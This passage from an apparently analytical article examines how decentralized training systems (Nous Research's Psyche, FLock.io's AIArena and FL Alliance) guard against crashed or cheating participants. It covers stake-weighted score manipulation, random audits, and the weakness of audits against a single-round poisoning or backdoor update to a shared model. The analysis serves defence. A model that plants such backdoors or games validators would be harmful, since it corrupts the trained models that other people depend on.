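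If a participant in Psyche crashes and stops sending updates, the others report it to the contract, which removes it after enough complaints and assigns its text to someone else. Randomly chosen witnesses also use a Bloom filter to record which updates have arrived. This is a compact list that never misses an update added to it but occasionally appears to contain one that wasn't. The records don't show whether the sender computed an update correctly.

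To check the computation, Nous Research proposes giving the same text to more than one participant and comparing their updates. Honest updates will still differ slightly, because different processors round numbers differently and the participants' copies of the model are not quite identical, so the comparison needs a tolerance. A tolerance that is too strict would reject honest work, but one that is too loose would let an attacker push the model slightly in the same direction every round. Nous Research proposes three similarity measures, each meant to catch tricks the others miss, but calls practical verification "still an open problem".

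Psyche avoided much of this problem at first by controlling who could join. OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* reports that Nous Research initially had to approve everyone who supplied computing power. The first run, Consilience, therefore tested distributed training among approved participants, not defence against strangers. Nous Research planned to train this 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The version that Lidin and colleagues evaluated had been trained on 1.2 trillion and scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing among four answers would give.

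Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the run proved training over the internet was possible, and announces a move to training several models in parallel. It also claims that Solana contracts coordinate the runs "with no human intermediary". That may be true of the scheduling, but people at Nous Research still chose the models and the training data mix.

### FLock.io

FLock.io, which partly funded the research on staked voting, has two training products. *AIArena* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which participants train complete models on public data or their own and compete for rewards. Validators score the models on test data from the task's creator. From April to December 2024, the system ran on a test version of the Base blockchain and attracted 1,051 validators and 603 participants who trained models. Another 63,265 people only lent their tokens to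 others for a share of the rewards.

A validator's influence grows with its stake, and its pay depends partly on how close its scores are to the weighted average. Suppose that one validator holds 60% of the stake and gives a good model a score of 0.2, while everyone else gives it 0.9. The official score is then

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.48$$

which is closer to 0.2 than to 0.9. The dishonest validator not only lowers the score but also looks more accurate than the honest ones.

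Wang and colleagues also reserve a second set of test data for validators to use near the end, which makes it harder to tailor a model to the test. Validators can challenge a model they suspect is stolen, and its owner must then prove that they trained it. The participation figures don't measure how many people tried to cheat or how often these safeguards caught them. Tokens on a test network normally have no market value, so attackers had less to gain than they would on Bittensor. According to FLock.io's guide, *AI Arena*, the company's own team creates all the tasks for now. The company therefore decides what participants train and supplies the data that determine who wins.

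The second product, FL Alliance, is closer to federated learning because participants keep their data private. It uses the random proposers, voters and deposits that Dong and colleagues tested. FLock.io's white paper lists majority voting and the loss of deposits as the product's defences against poisoning, but the measured evidence for these defences still comes from the simulations with 50 clients. The company's announcement, *Introducing FL Alliance*, describes open participation as a future feature.

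### Public text and private records

Gauntlet can check whether a peer used its assigned text because the validator has the same text. Psyche can have a second participant repeat a piece of work. Either check would require a hospital network to disclose patients' records.

If auditors can repeat a peer's work, even occasional checks can expose persistent cheating. Suppose auditors repeat a random 5% of a peer's rounds and always recognise false work. A peer that cheats in 100 rounds goes undetected with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A peer that cheats in only one round goes undetected 95% of the time, so audits are much weaker against a backdoor that needs only one round.

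Gauntlet also benefits from a uniform source of text. Lidin and colleagues could scale all updates to the same size because they expected honest peers with similar data to send updates of similar size. Hospitals with different patients do not have similar data, so equalising their updates would distort honest differences. The success of open language-model training is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would protect a medical network.

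If the shared text is poisoned, honest peers will train on it, and anyone who repeats their work will get the same poisoned update. But because the text is public, participants can at least inspect it and argue about what to remove.

### Why phone systems keep a server

The large federated learning systems for phones whose operators have published detailed designs use central servers. These include Google's system for Android and the one described in *Papaya*, although the descriptions date from 2019 and 2021. Their designers focused on scale and unreliable devices. Phones that drop in and out of training would be poorly suited to maintaining a ledger, and the operators' servers already recover quickly from crashes.

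The operator of a phone keyboard also writes the training software and distributes the trained model. For a blockchain to help users who distrust the operator, independent parties would have to run some of its nodes, and users would need a way to check that the software on their phones follows the published rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect attackers to control few phones, so the operator has little reason to share control for protection against poisoning.
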